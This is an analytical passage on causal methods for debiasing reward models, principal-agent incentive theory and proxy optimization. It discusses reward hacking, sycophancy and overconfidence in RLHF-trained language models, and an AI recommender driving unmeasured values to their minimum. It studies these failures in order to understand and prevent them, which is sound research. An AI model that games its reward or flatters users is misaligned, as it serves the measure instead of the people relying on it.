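A correlation between length and reward doesn't prove that a reward model is biased, because a good one would also tend to score long answers higher. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates the causal effect of a feature on the score by asking a language model to rewrite each answer so that only that feature changes.

Rewriting an answer to change its length usually changes other things too. Suppose that being long adds 0.2 to an answer's score and that correcting its typos adds 0.3. A language model that shortens a long, sloppy answer will probably correct the typos as well. The score then rises by 0.1, which makes length look harmful. To avoid this, Reber and colleagues have the model lengthen the short version again, and they compare the scores of the two rewrites. Neither has typos, so the scores differ by 0.2, the true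 effect of length.

They prove that this works if the side effects of rewriting don't depend on its direction and affect the score additively. The first condition is doubtful for length, because a model may add information when asked to lengthen an answer and cut information when asked to shorten it. Even a perfect estimate would give only the effect of length on the score, and a designer would still have to compare that with the effect of length on quality.

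Corrections can also fail on data unlike those used to fit them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that, on such data, the rank correlation between reward and length for AllenAI-Llama-8B rose from 0.37 to 0.44 after the correction.

### Penalizing dependence on length

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from a graph of how people label answers. The true reward affects the label, as it should, but a spurious factor Z, such as length, also has a direct arrow to the label. A model trained on the labels learns both effects. Wang and colleagues want a score with *counterfactual invariance* to Z, meaning that

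r(T(z)) = r(T(z′))

for all values z and z′, where T(z) is the prompt and answer as they would have been if Z had been z.

Checking this directly would require versions of the same answer at different lengths, which are hard to produce. Wang and colleagues instead require the score to be statistically independent of Z. They sort answers into 10, 20 or 30 bands by length and minimize

−E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))] + λ Σ MMD(Pₘ, Pₘ′)

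where Pₘ is the distribution of scores in band m. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are, and the sum covers all pairs of bands. A larger λ pushes the bands towards the same distribution of scores.

Wang and colleagues note that independence is only a necessary condition for invariance, so a score could pass the test and still respond to length. If length and quality share a cause, independence isn't necessary either. In the worked example, the score I is invariant to padding but correlated with length, so the penalty applies to it. If λ is large enough, the penalty favours a score like I − 0.5L. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming in their graph that the part of an answer unaffected by Z is independent of Z, which leaves out the common cause that Gao and colleagues described.

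A conditional version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers. This helps when the label accounts for the whole correlation between quality and the spurious factor. For length, some of the problem remains because informativeness also varies among preferred answers.

The experiments fine-tuned Llama-3 8B with reinforcement learning and compared both versions with a standard reward model:

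- **Sycophancy.** The researchers put "Yes, you are right." before 80 per cent of the preferred answers and 20 per cent of the rejected ones in a partly synthetic dataset. With the standard reward model, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase on 93 per cent of test prompts. This fell to 63 per cent with the unconditional penalty and 20 per cent with the conditional one.
- **Length.** On the Alpaca dataset, they trained 60 models with the conditional penalty and 56 with a standard reward model, most of them with an ordinary length penalty. The causal models generally had better win rates against the starting model for a given length.
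- **Concepts.** They altered reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon so that positive reviews always mentioned a particular topic, such as food. For the concept of price on Yelp, the conditional penalty cut a measure of bias from 18.9 to 0.5 and raised accuracy on reviews mentioning price from 71 to 99 per cent. For music on IMDB, it cut bias from 13.5 to 2.9, but accuracy fell from 74 to 56 per cent.
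- **Discrimination.** They took 35,567 conversations that mentioned demographic groups from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and used 90 per cent of them for training. An average discrimination score fell from 0.121 to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one.

The sycophancy result fits the objection to unconditional independence. The phrase was more common in preferred answers, so even a score that tracked only correctness would have been correlated with the phrase overall. That correlation disappears among preferred answers alone. The drop in accuracy on IMDB shows that the conditional version can remove useful information too.

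### Splitting the representation

Wang and colleagues' method needs someone to name the spurious factor in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this requirement. In their graph, a prompt and answer contain causal factors zᶜ and non-causal factors zⁿᶜ, and both kinds of factors have arrows to the predicted reward. Their model, CausalRM, is designed to remove the arrow from zⁿᶜ to the predicted reward.

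A language model first turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h. An encoder converts h into 128 numbers for zᶜ and 512 for zⁿᶜ, and the part that computes the reward sees only zᶜ. The encoder and the other main parts of the model minimize

L_pref + λ₁KLᶜ + λ₂L_rec + λ₃KLⁿᶜ − λ₄L_adv.

L_pref is the usual preference loss. The two KL terms keep zᶜ and zⁿᶜ close to random noise, which limits how much information they carry. L_rec is the error in reconstructing h from zᶜ and zⁿᶜ together, so it penalizes lost information. L_adv is the loss of an adversary trained to predict people's preferences from zⁿᶜ alone. The adversary is trained to minimize this loss and the encoder to increase it, which pushes information about preferences out of zⁿᶜ.

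Yang and colleagues tested CausalRM on mathematics, with preference pairs built from the OpenMathInstruct-1 dataset, and on dialogue, with HH-RLHF. The base models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The main baselines were a standard reward model; GoalRM, which learns by contrasting preferred and rejected answers; and InfoRM, which limits information without splitting it. They also compared CausalRM with Wang and colleagues' penalty and with ODIN, which separates length from quality in the reward model's output. Unlike CausalRM, these two methods were given the feature to remove.

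The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each reward model ranked the preferred answer higher. For the dialogue results, the researchers added a stock opening phrase to 80 per cent of preferred training answers and 20 per cent of rejected ones. "New" means data from sources other than the training set.

| Reward model | Mathematics | Mathematics, new | Dialogue, planted phrase | Dialogue, planted phrase, new |
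|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9 | 83.0 | 59.2 | 53.9 |
| ODIN | 68.8 | 83.2 | 66.7 | 57.5 |
| MMD penalty | 69.3 | 83.6 | 67.1 | 57.9 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 70.6 | 61.2 |

CausalRM's average score also varied least with the length of a correct solution. The standard deviation across length bands was 0.03, compared with 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN. The main baselines tended to score long solutions *lower*, possibly because harder problems need longer solutions and produce more mistakes. Difficulty would then be a common cause of length and mistakes, and would link length to lower quality.

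The best evidence comes from the mathematical accuracy of language models trained with these rewards, because mathematical answers can be checked directly. On familiar benchmarks, training with CausalRM led to 74.0 per cent correct final answers, compared with 67.8 for the standard reward model, 72.5 for GoalRM and 48.0 for InfoRM. InfoRM scored so low apparently because its language model often failed to give the final answer in the required format. In dialogue, another language model rated the answers from CausalRM training better than those from standard reward model training in 54.8 per cent of comparisons and worse in 12.1 per cent, with the rest tied.

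### Who decides what is spurious?

Wang and colleagues define "true" causality in a footnote as what the user believes to be true. Their method enforces that belief without testing it. In their sycophancy prompts, for example, the user always suggests the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right" is accurate. The training data can't settle whether the reply is also sycophantic, because that is a judgement about manners.

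Other methods require similar decisions. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold-text markers, and treats each as a bias, although a paragraph break can make a long answer easier to read.

CausalRM avoids the list, but what counts as causal then depends on people's labels. Suppose labellers like long answers. Wang and colleagues' graph represents this preference as a direct arrow from length to the label, and a designer who considers it a bias can name and penalize it. CausalRM has no instruction to penalize length, and because length does affect the labels in this case, a model that correctly identified their causes would keep it.

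### Can preference data identify the split?

Past data on length and quality alone can't distinguish a true effect of 0.2 from one of 0.7, or a mediator from a confounded proxy.

CausalRM's objective has the same problem. The adversary pushes anything that predicts preferences out of zⁿᶜ. If length predicts preferences, the adversary pushes it out too, and the reconstruction term then favours keeping length in zᶜ, where it can affect the reward. The objective therefore separates features that predict preferences from those that don't, rather than causes from non-causes. CausalRM still did better than this argument suggests. The planted phrase predicted preferences in training, but it reduced CausalRM's accuracy on familiar dialogue data by only 1.7 points, compared with 11.4 for the standard model.

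Yang and colleagues acknowledge that recovering causes from preference data alone is an open problem in general. But they prove that zᶜ can be recovered, up to a reversible relabelling, if the data come from sufficiently varied environments that differ only in their spurious factors. The proof also requires that the learned zᶜ has the same distribution in every environment and retains everything needed to predict the reward, and that the true zᶜ contains nothing superfluous.

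The worked example shows why varied environments help. The slope of quality on length is b + c/Var(L), where b is the true effect and c reflects the common cause. With Var(L) = 2, the slope is 0.7. If a second group of writers varies more in how much they pad, so that u has variance 3 and L has variance 4, the slope is 0.45. An analyst who knows that only the padding differs can solve the two equations and get b = 0.2. But CausalRM's training objective has no term that compares environments, so the theorem describes when the split is possible but doesn't guarantee that training finds it.

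The researchers also ran an experiment in which they changed only the final answer in mathematical solutions, from right to wrong or the reverse. CausalRM's score moved in the correct direction in about 86 per cent of cases, compared with about 64 per cent for the standard model. This experiment intervenes on something that determines quality, though few goals have a part that is so easy to edit. It shows that CausalRM responds to correctness, but the evidence that it is insensitive to length comes from comparisons between existing solutions.

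### The score, the label and the goal

The final variable in both Yang and colleagues' graph and the one in *CoLD* (2025) is the predicted reward. *CoLD* concerns models that score individual steps of a mathematical solution. In its graph, correctness and length both affect the predicted score, and its method estimates the contribution of length and subtracts it. Both graphs describe what a reward model has learned. Removing an arrow from either one changes the score, but whether this helps depends on how length affects the goal, which a different graph would have to show.

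Wang and colleagues' graph does include the true reward, separately from the label. But even unbiased labels may not be enough. Gao and colleagues point out that labellers can choose answers that only appear to match their intent, and cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that length affects true reward directly, by making answers more comprehensive, and indirectly, through other features such as hedging. They think preference data can't fully reveal which features are spurious. Most corrections remove a statistical association instead of a causal effect.

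They retested one such correction on five reward models, using each model to pick the best of several answers. Across all AlpacaEval prompts together, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, reward was now negatively correlated with length in four of the models, and in three of those the correlation was stronger than the original. As with I − 0.5L, a reward can penalize length even when its overall correlation with length is near zero.

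Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. This is because the same corrected reward can have different effects on different starting models. The remedy is to optimize a model against the corrected reward, then measure the quality of its new answers and other features that might have changed. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases, and none reported all of this.

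Their own experiment shows what such a check can find. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token (a word or part of a word). With the largest penalty, average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU stayed the same. But on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answers, accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty caused neither change.

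Lamparth and colleagues explain the result as a shift in optimization from length to confidence. Hedging takes extra words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a length penalty further discourages hedging. Cutting useful content may also have caused some of the lost accuracy, but the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of confidence. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

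## Teaching to the test: effort, distorted measures and incomplete proxies

A bonus at work can have side effects much like those of a length penalty, because people can do more of what it rewards by doing less of their other work. Economists study this problem with principal–agent models, in which a principal wants work done, and an agent decides how to do it and bears the burden of the effort.

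*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses the dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents, who preferred a fixed wage, expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing in favour of the basic skills that standardized exams test. Which side is right depends on how much the untested skills matter and how much teaching the tested skills takes away from teaching the others.

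### A bonus for the tested skill

Let t₁ be the effort a teacher puts into tested skills and t₂ the effort that goes into untested ones. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the teacher's personal cost is

½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 3(t₁ + t₂).

The last term means that teachers like teaching, up to a point, and would do some of it without a bonus. The term ½t₁t₂ means that effort on one skill makes effort on the other more tiring. If the school pays a bonus of p for each unit of t₁, the teacher's best choice is

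t₁ = 2 + 4p/3,  t₂ = 2 − 2p/3.

With no bonus, the teacher puts 2 units of effort into tested teaching (t₁) and 2 into untested teaching (t₂). A bonus of 1 raises t₁ to 3.33 and lowers t₂ to 1.33. If a unit of tested teaching is worth 1 to the students and a unit of untested teaching is worth 2, the total value to them is 6 both before and after, although the teacher's total effort rises from 4 units to 4.67.

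If a unit of tested teaching is worth v₁ and a unit of untested teaching v₂, the bonus that maximizes value minus the teacher's cost is

p = v₁ − ½v₂.

The best bonus is ½ if the tested and untested skills are both worth 1, and zero if the untested skill is worth twice as much as the tested one. If the untested skill is worth more than twice as much, the school should ideally penalize high test scores, even though the tested skill is valuable and the test measures it perfectly. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula, the best bonus is closer to zero when scores are noisy and the teacher dislikes risk.

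In the causal graph, the bonus affects the students through t₁, which the test measures, and through t₂, which it doesn't. The path through t₂ is a side path, and its effect is negative here because the two activities compete. If the cost term were −½t₁t₂, the activities would support each other, as studying and contributing could for the software company's applicants. The best bonus would then be v₁ + ½v₂.

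Any bonus for a measurable part of a job can do damage. Holmstrom and Milgrom ask why home remodelling contracts so rarely reward finishing on time, when delays are common and homeowners hate them. Suppose that the contractor's cost depends only on total effort, that nobody can measure care and courtesy, and that a job done without any care is worthless. Then even the smallest bonus for speed leads the contractor to put all effort into speed. With a fixed wage, the contractor is willing to work up to some limit and doesn't mind how that effort is divided, so the homeowner can ask for both speed and care. The fixed wage is best even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. Commercial construction contracts do often reward finishing on time, which fits the theory if, as Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest, commercial buyers find it easier to specify and monitor quality.

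Pay in the fast-food industry is also consistent with the model. Franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee owns the business and loses money if its long-term value falls, while a salaried manager does not. A strong reward for sales is therefore less likely to make the franchisee neglect that value. However, franchisees and managers may differ in other ways too.

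Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest redesigning jobs so that one worker does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. If different teachers taught basic skills and higher-order thinking, a bonus for the first teacher would no longer reduce the second teacher's effort. This removes the arrow from the bonus to t₂ without requiring a better test.

An employer can also choose which agent to hire. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) shows that a company may do best to appoint a manager biased towards the activity that the company measures badly, such as social impact. The company can then reward profits more strongly without distorting how the manager divides resources. A school could likewise offer a larger test bonus to a teacher who would never stop teaching creative writing.

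A teacher can still raise scores without teaching anything. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention that a school in Greenville, South Carolina, caught a teacher in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test. A model with only two kinds of teaching has no variable for giving out answers.

### Distortion as an angle

*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that paying for something other than the principal's objective generally fails to produce the best incentives, even if the agent is indifferent to risk. Baker's later work measures the distortion by an angle, and *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) relates that angle to the amount of value lost.

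Let a be a list of efforts, one for each task. Each unit of effort on a task changes the goal by the corresponding entry of f and the measure by the corresponding entry of g, so that, leaving out noise,

G = f·a,  M = g·a

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Effort costs the agent ½|a|², half the sum of the squared efforts. If the principal pays s per unit of M, the agent maximizes s(g·a) − ½|a|² and chooses a = sg. The surplus, which is value minus the cost of effort, is then

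s(f·g) − ½s²|g|².

The best pay rate is s = (f·g)/|g|². Substituting it gives

½(f·g)²/|g|² = ½|f|²cos²θ

where θ is the angle between f and g. The most that anyone could achieve is ½|f|², so cos²θ is the share of the possible surplus that the best contract obtains. The table uses f = (1, 1), for which the best possible surplus is 1.

| Effects on the measure, g | Best pay rate, s | Efforts chosen | Surplus |
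|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 0.6 | (1.2, 0.6) | 0.9 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | (1, 1) | 1 |

A measure that covers only one of two equally important tasks yields half the possible surplus. A measure that rises with effort on the first task and falls with effort on the second yields none, so the principal should not tie pay to it. A measure that always moves opposite to the goal works perfectly, because the principal can reward low values.

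The best contract never makes the surplus negative, because the principal can always set the pay rate s to zero. Harm comes from paying too much for a distorted measure. With g = (1, 0) and s = 3, the agent produces a value of 3 at a cost of 4.5, so the surplus is −1.5.

### Why correlation is no guide to incentives

The entries of f and g are effects of actions. They say nothing about how closely the goal and the measure go together in past data, because that also depends on noise. To separate the two, let a₁ and a₂ be departures from a teacher's usual effort, so that a negative number means neglect, and let N be how well prepared the students were when they arrived. Suppose

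G = a₁ + a₂ + N,  M = a₁ − a₂ + N.

On a fixed wage, every teacher chooses a₁ = a₂ = 0. M and G then both equal N, so their correlation is 1 and M predicts G perfectly. If the school instead pays s per unit of M, every teacher chooses a₁ = s and a₂ = −s, which raises M by 2s but doesn't change G. The correlation is still 1, because every teacher responds in the same way.

Conversely, suppose the measure is M = a₁ + a₂ + N′, where N′ is independent of N. M and G are uncorrelated in the fixed-wage data, so an analyst would probably discard the measure. Yet a pay rate of 1 leads teachers who don't mind risk to choose the best possible efforts. With the first measure, M and G have a common cause, the students' preparation, which teachers can't influence.

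Noise does matter if the agent dislikes risk. In Budde's formula, the surplus becomes

½(f·g)²/(|g|² + ρσ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in M and ρ is the agent's aversion to risk. With g = (1, 1) and ρσ² = 2, the surplus is 0.5, the same as for a noiseless measure of only one task. A principal may therefore have to choose between a noisy measure of the right thing and a precise measure of part of it.

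The surplus obtained with a distorted measure also depends on the cost of effort. Budde gives an example where only the first task has value, f = (1, 0), but the measure rewards both equally, g = (1, 1). The cosine formula predicts half of the maximum surplus. If the cost is instead a₁² − a₁a₂ + a₂², so that effort on each task makes the other easier, the surplus is three quarters of the maximum. An agent who cared only about the goal would then also do some of the second task, so rewarding it wastes less effort. The principal therefore needs to know the agent's costs, as well as the two sets of effects, to predict the loss from a distorted measure.

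### Optimizing an incomplete proxy to the limit

In these contracts, the principal decides how strongly to reward the measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) instead analyses what happens when an AI system pursues a measure as far as it can. The measures it studies are incomplete proxies, which leave out some of the things the goal depends on.

The world has L attributes that people care about, and more of each is better. Each attribute has a minimum value, and limited resources make some combinations infeasible. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of them. The main result assumes only that the robot moves the world gradually through feasible states until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value.

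Their example is a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. G is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy M, because well-being is hard to measure. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being (the starting values are invented).

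| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy, M | Goal, G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, the recommender works as its designers intended. Between the first two rows, it trades some diversity and well-being for more revenue and engagement, and the trade is worthwhile. Later trades are on worse and worse terms. In the last step, the proxy gains 0.14 and the goal loses 1.86.

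The attributes missing from the proxy lie on side paths from the recommender's choices to the goal, as nail size does in the nail factory example. To know whether such a path helps or harms the goal, we need the resource limit as well as the graph. Once the site has no slack left, it can increase revenue and engagement only by reducing something else.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

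This need not be bad, since the lowest value might be acceptable. Their main theorem gives a condition under which it becomes arbitrarily bad. The condition is that, for any level u, the states that stay within the resource limit and have G of at least u form a compact set (here, closed and bounded) when the lowest values are ignored. Roughly, if you keep changing the world in any one direction, you eventually reach states that either exceed the resource limit or have G below u.

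When the condition holds, the proxy has a maximum value among the states where G is at least u. Lowering an omitted attribute from the state that reaches this maximum frees resources that can raise the proxy further. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state with G of at least u, so its G must be below u. A robot that keeps raising the proxy will also exceed this maximum, and G will then be below u. The argument works for any u and any incomplete proxy, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

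A smaller example shows how much depends on that proviso. It comes from Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper about the theorem. There are two attributes, with

G = x + y,  2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20,  M = x.

The best feasible state has x = y = 3.32, which gives G = 6.64. A robot that maximizes x drives y to its lowest feasible value.

| Lowest possible y | Final x | Final G |
|---|---|---|
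| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

If the world starts at x = y = 3, where G is 6, the robot does no lasting harm in the first row but a great deal in the last.

The recommender example can't produce the losses in the lower rows. The theorem assumes that lowering any attribute always frees resources, but the recommender's limit applies to the squares of the attributes, so a diversity of −1 uses as many resources as a diversity of 1. The robot therefore stops lowering attributes at zero, and G never ends below 14.14. The example does show a rise followed by a fall, which is probably the more common worry.

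If the compactness condition fails, the theorem implies only that some incomplete proxy avoids the harm. Neth gives a case with G = x + 2y and the limit x + y ≤ 5. Maximizing y is harmless, because each unit of x that the robot gives up allows one more unit of y, which adds twice as much to G. Maximizing x is harmful, and the harm is greater the lower y can go.

### Is compactness the right condition?

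Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't show that a given robot will do harm. In the example with y at least 0, the condition holds, but a world that starts at x = y = 2 improves from 4 to 4.25. The theorem describes what would happen if y could fall further, which may not be possible.

The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes any goal with a limit on how bad things can get. If we replace G by 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1, the ranking of states stays the same and the robot ends in the same corner, but the condition now fails. This makes it hard to accept the condition as an explanation of why the proxy fails.

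Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance.** In every feasible state where G is as high as possible, at least one omitted attribute is above its lowest value.
- **Actual Balance.** Some omitted attribute is above its lowest value at the start, and every feasible state in which it has its lowest value is worse than the starting state.

The robot ends with every omitted attribute at its lowest value. If Minimal Balance holds, it therefore doesn't reach the best state, and if Actual Balance holds, it ends in a worse state than it started in. In the example where y must be at least 0, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point. The corner has G = 4.25, so Actual Balance holds from x = y = 3, where G is 6, but not from x = y = 2.

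These conditions correspond to two losses. Neth's ideal proxy loss is how much worse the robot's final state is than the best state, here 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.39. Actual proxy loss is how much worse the final state is than the starting state, which is 1.75 from the higher starting point and −0.25 from the lower. Someone needs the ideal loss to decide whether to replace a proxy with something better, and the actual loss to decide whether to switch the robot on at all.

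Actual Balance describes proxy failure better than compactness does, but it is very close to the conclusion it supports. With only two attributes, the condition and the conclusion are equivalent. Among the states with y at its lowest value, the robot's final state has the most x and therefore the highest G, so all of these states are worse than the start if the final state is. With more attributes, the condition requires more than this, but a designer would still have to compare the present world with worlds in which something unmeasured has disappeared. That is often possible in extreme cases. Neth's example is a philosophy department that maximizes its number of publications, and few people would need a formal measure of significance to see that papers with no significance are worse than what the department publishes now.

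We can't tell from either condition how soon the harm will arrive. A robot that stops early may do only good, as the recommender would if its designers switched it off at the second row.

### Keeping the omitted attributes safe

One of the two main remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to have the robot leave every omitted attribute exactly as it is. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, as long as the proxy's attributes contribute to it in the same way as they contribute to the goal. This constraint goes further than a path-specific objective, which only removes the incentive to influence a variable. It can also leave the robot with nothing to do. In the recommender's starting state, diversity and well-being use 98 of the 100 units of resources, and revenue and engagement already make the best use of the other 2.

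The other remedy is to change the proxy as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the gain in G from raising it slightly, divided by the resources this takes. People choose the most sensitive attributes for the proxy, let the robot work for a short time, and choose again. For the recommender, sensitivity is 1/(2 × the attribute's value), so people first choose revenue and engagement, which have a sensitivity of ½ each, compared with 1/14 each for diversity and well-being. The four sensitivities become equal when each attribute is 5. People then switch the robot off, in what is the best state in this example.

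This requires a robot that doesn't waste anything. A wasteful one could destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the best policy against the worst such robot is never to switch it on. Even an efficient robot must move slowly enough for people to respond. In general, the process stops as soon as the most sensitive omitted attribute matches those in the proxy, which may be well before the best state. The process converges to the best state if the remedies are combined, so that the proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes and the robot leaves the others unchanged.

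Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything. A designer who could measure the sensitivity of community well-being would already know most of what the proxy was supposed to make unnecessary. Neth suggests a more modest policy of optimizing the best available proxy, stopping when things get worse, and looking for a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether G is rising or falling, though even that can be hard to get, especially if the effects are delayed. G may also fall for reasons unrelated to the robot, so someone has to work out the cause before deciding whether to stop.

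### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, bring the economic models back to AI. They argue that reward hacking, by which they mean getting high scores without meeting the designers' objectives, is a "structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of an answer or a piece of work has at least two dimensions.
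2. The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited budget of effort.
5. When an agent has several tools, the number of quality dimensions grows at least in proportion to the number of pairs of tools.

Let wᵢ be the true value of dimension i and rᵢ the reward for it. The agent acts as if dimension i had the effective weight

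λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if not. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the evaluation drives the agent, as opposed to the designers' objective, which it has partly absorbed in training. Effort on each dimension has diminishing returns.

The main proposition, which uses only the first four axioms, states that the agent puts too little effort into unmeasured dimensions and that the total value falls short of the best possible. This is correct given the effective weights. Every weight in the agent's objective is at least 1 − λ times its true value, and the measured dimensions get additional weight. With a fixed budget, the extra effort they attract comes at least partly from the unmeasured dimensions.

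But the axioms don't lead to those weights. The second axiom requires only that the evaluation have fewer dimensions than quality, while the formula assumes that the evaluation omits some dimensions completely. A single score equal to Σwᵢqᵢ, where qᵢ is quality on dimension i, has one dimension and omits nothing. In the angle model, this is the case g = f, which produces no distortion. Wang and Huang consider the objection that one overall score might cover everything, and reply that a single number loses most of the information about quality. That is true, but the designers' own objective in their model is also a single number. The distortion comes from omitting dimensions or weighting them wrongly. Real scores surely do both, but having few dimensions doesn't imply that they do.

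### Testing the distortion index

Wang and Huang want to predict before deployment where an agent will cheat. Developers can often calculate a reward model's response to each dimension, and can ask experts or users for the true weights. The distortion index Dᵢ is the effective weight divided by the true weight. Wang and Huang state that, if effort is equally productive on every dimension, a dimension with a higher index gets more effort. They also state that a measured dimension gets more than the ideal effort exactly when its index is above 1.

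Both statements are false in general. Suppose that effort e on any dimension produces quality 2√e and that the budget is 1. The agent then divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the effective weights, which makes examples easy to check. In every example here, λ is 0.5 and the evaluation covers the first two of three dimensions.

| True weights | Rewards | Index, measured dimensions | Effort, measured dimensions | Ideal effort |
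|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 1 | 2, 4 | 1.5, 1.0 | 0.12, 0.86 | 0.06, 0.89 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.2, 9 | 1.1, 5.0 | 0.05, 0.94 | 0.33, 0.33 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.44, 0.44 | 0.33, 0.33 |

In the first row, the dimension with the lower index gets seven times as much effort because its true weight is four times as large. Effort follows the effective weight, so the claimed ranking holds only when the true weights are equal. In the second row, the first dimension has an index above 1 but gets about a seventh of its ideal effort, because the very large reward for the other dimension draws effort away from it. In the third row, both measured dimensions have an index below 1 and get too much effort.

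The index is still useful with a different cutoff. At the agent's optimum, one more unit of effort adds the same amount to the agent's objective on every dimension. Call this amount μ, and let μ₀ be the corresponding amount for the designers' objective at its own optimum. A dimension gets too much effort exactly when

Dᵢ > μ/μ₀.

The ratio is 2.97 in the second row, between the two indices, and 0.83 in the third, below both. With this production function, the index also correctly ranks the dimensions by the ratio of actual to ideal effort. A developer can therefore compare the indices with each other, but not with 1, to find which dimensions the reward favours relative to the others.

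Wang and Huang's example of sycophancy still holds after the correction. They suppose that a reward model overvalues pleasing the user by more than it overvalues factual accuracy. If these were the only two dimensions, the agent would indeed try too hard to please.

### More tools, less coverage

The fifth axiom leads to the claim that agents with many tools are structurally harder to evaluate. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If every tool and every pair adds one dimension of quality, there are 55 dimensions with ten tools and 5,050 with a hundred. A developer running five checks per tool would cover 91 per cent of the dimensions with ten tools and 10 per cent with a hundred. As the number of tools grows, the covered share tends to zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of that number.

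That follows if a constant share of all pairs interact. If each new tool interacts with only a handful of others, the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of tools, so coverage need not fall. Wang and Huang defend assuming a constant share by saying that the alternative is tools that don't interact at all, which would make combining them pointless. But combining tools is still useful when each new one interacts with only a few others.

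The argument has a larger gap in its link between coverage and harm. Wang and Huang conclude that distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a fixed level of coverage, and cite their main proposition for the claim that distortion rises as coverage falls. That claim isn't part of the proposition, and it isn't always true. A counterexample starts with the production function and budget from above, every true weight equal to 1, λ equal to 0.5, and an evaluation that covers a single dimension with a reward of 1.

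| Dimensions | Share covered | Best possible value | Value achieved | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2.828 | 2.683 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 10% | 6.325 | 6.102 | 0.223 |
| 100 | 1% | 20.000 | 19.904 | 0.096 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63.246 | 63.214 | 0.032 |

The loss rises at first and then shrinks towards zero. The agent gives all the unmeasured dimensions the same reduced weight, so it still divides its effort correctly among them. The measured dimension gets four times as much effort as any other, but this hardly matters when there are a thousand others. An agent that is barely evaluated is in nearly the same position as a teacher on a fixed wage. The loss could still grow with the number of tools if, for instance, developers kept raising the reward for the few things they could measure, but the proposition doesn't assume this.

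To help settle the matter, Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model more and more tools and measuring its work on dimensions that the evaluation leaves out. They predict that quality on those dimensions will fall.

The main proposition is also weaker than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, because it establishes an ideal loss, not an actual one. With rewards of 1.2 and 9, the agent badly neglects two of the three dimensions but still produces a value of 2.57 out of a possible 3.46, a large gain over having no agent. Doubling the agent's budget doubles its effort on every dimension, including the unmeasured one. Quality in this model starts at zero and can't go below it, so the agent can't make it worse than it was at the start. The recommender did harm because its site already had diversity and well-being that it could use up.

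## One graph, opposite outcomes: the size of the measurement error

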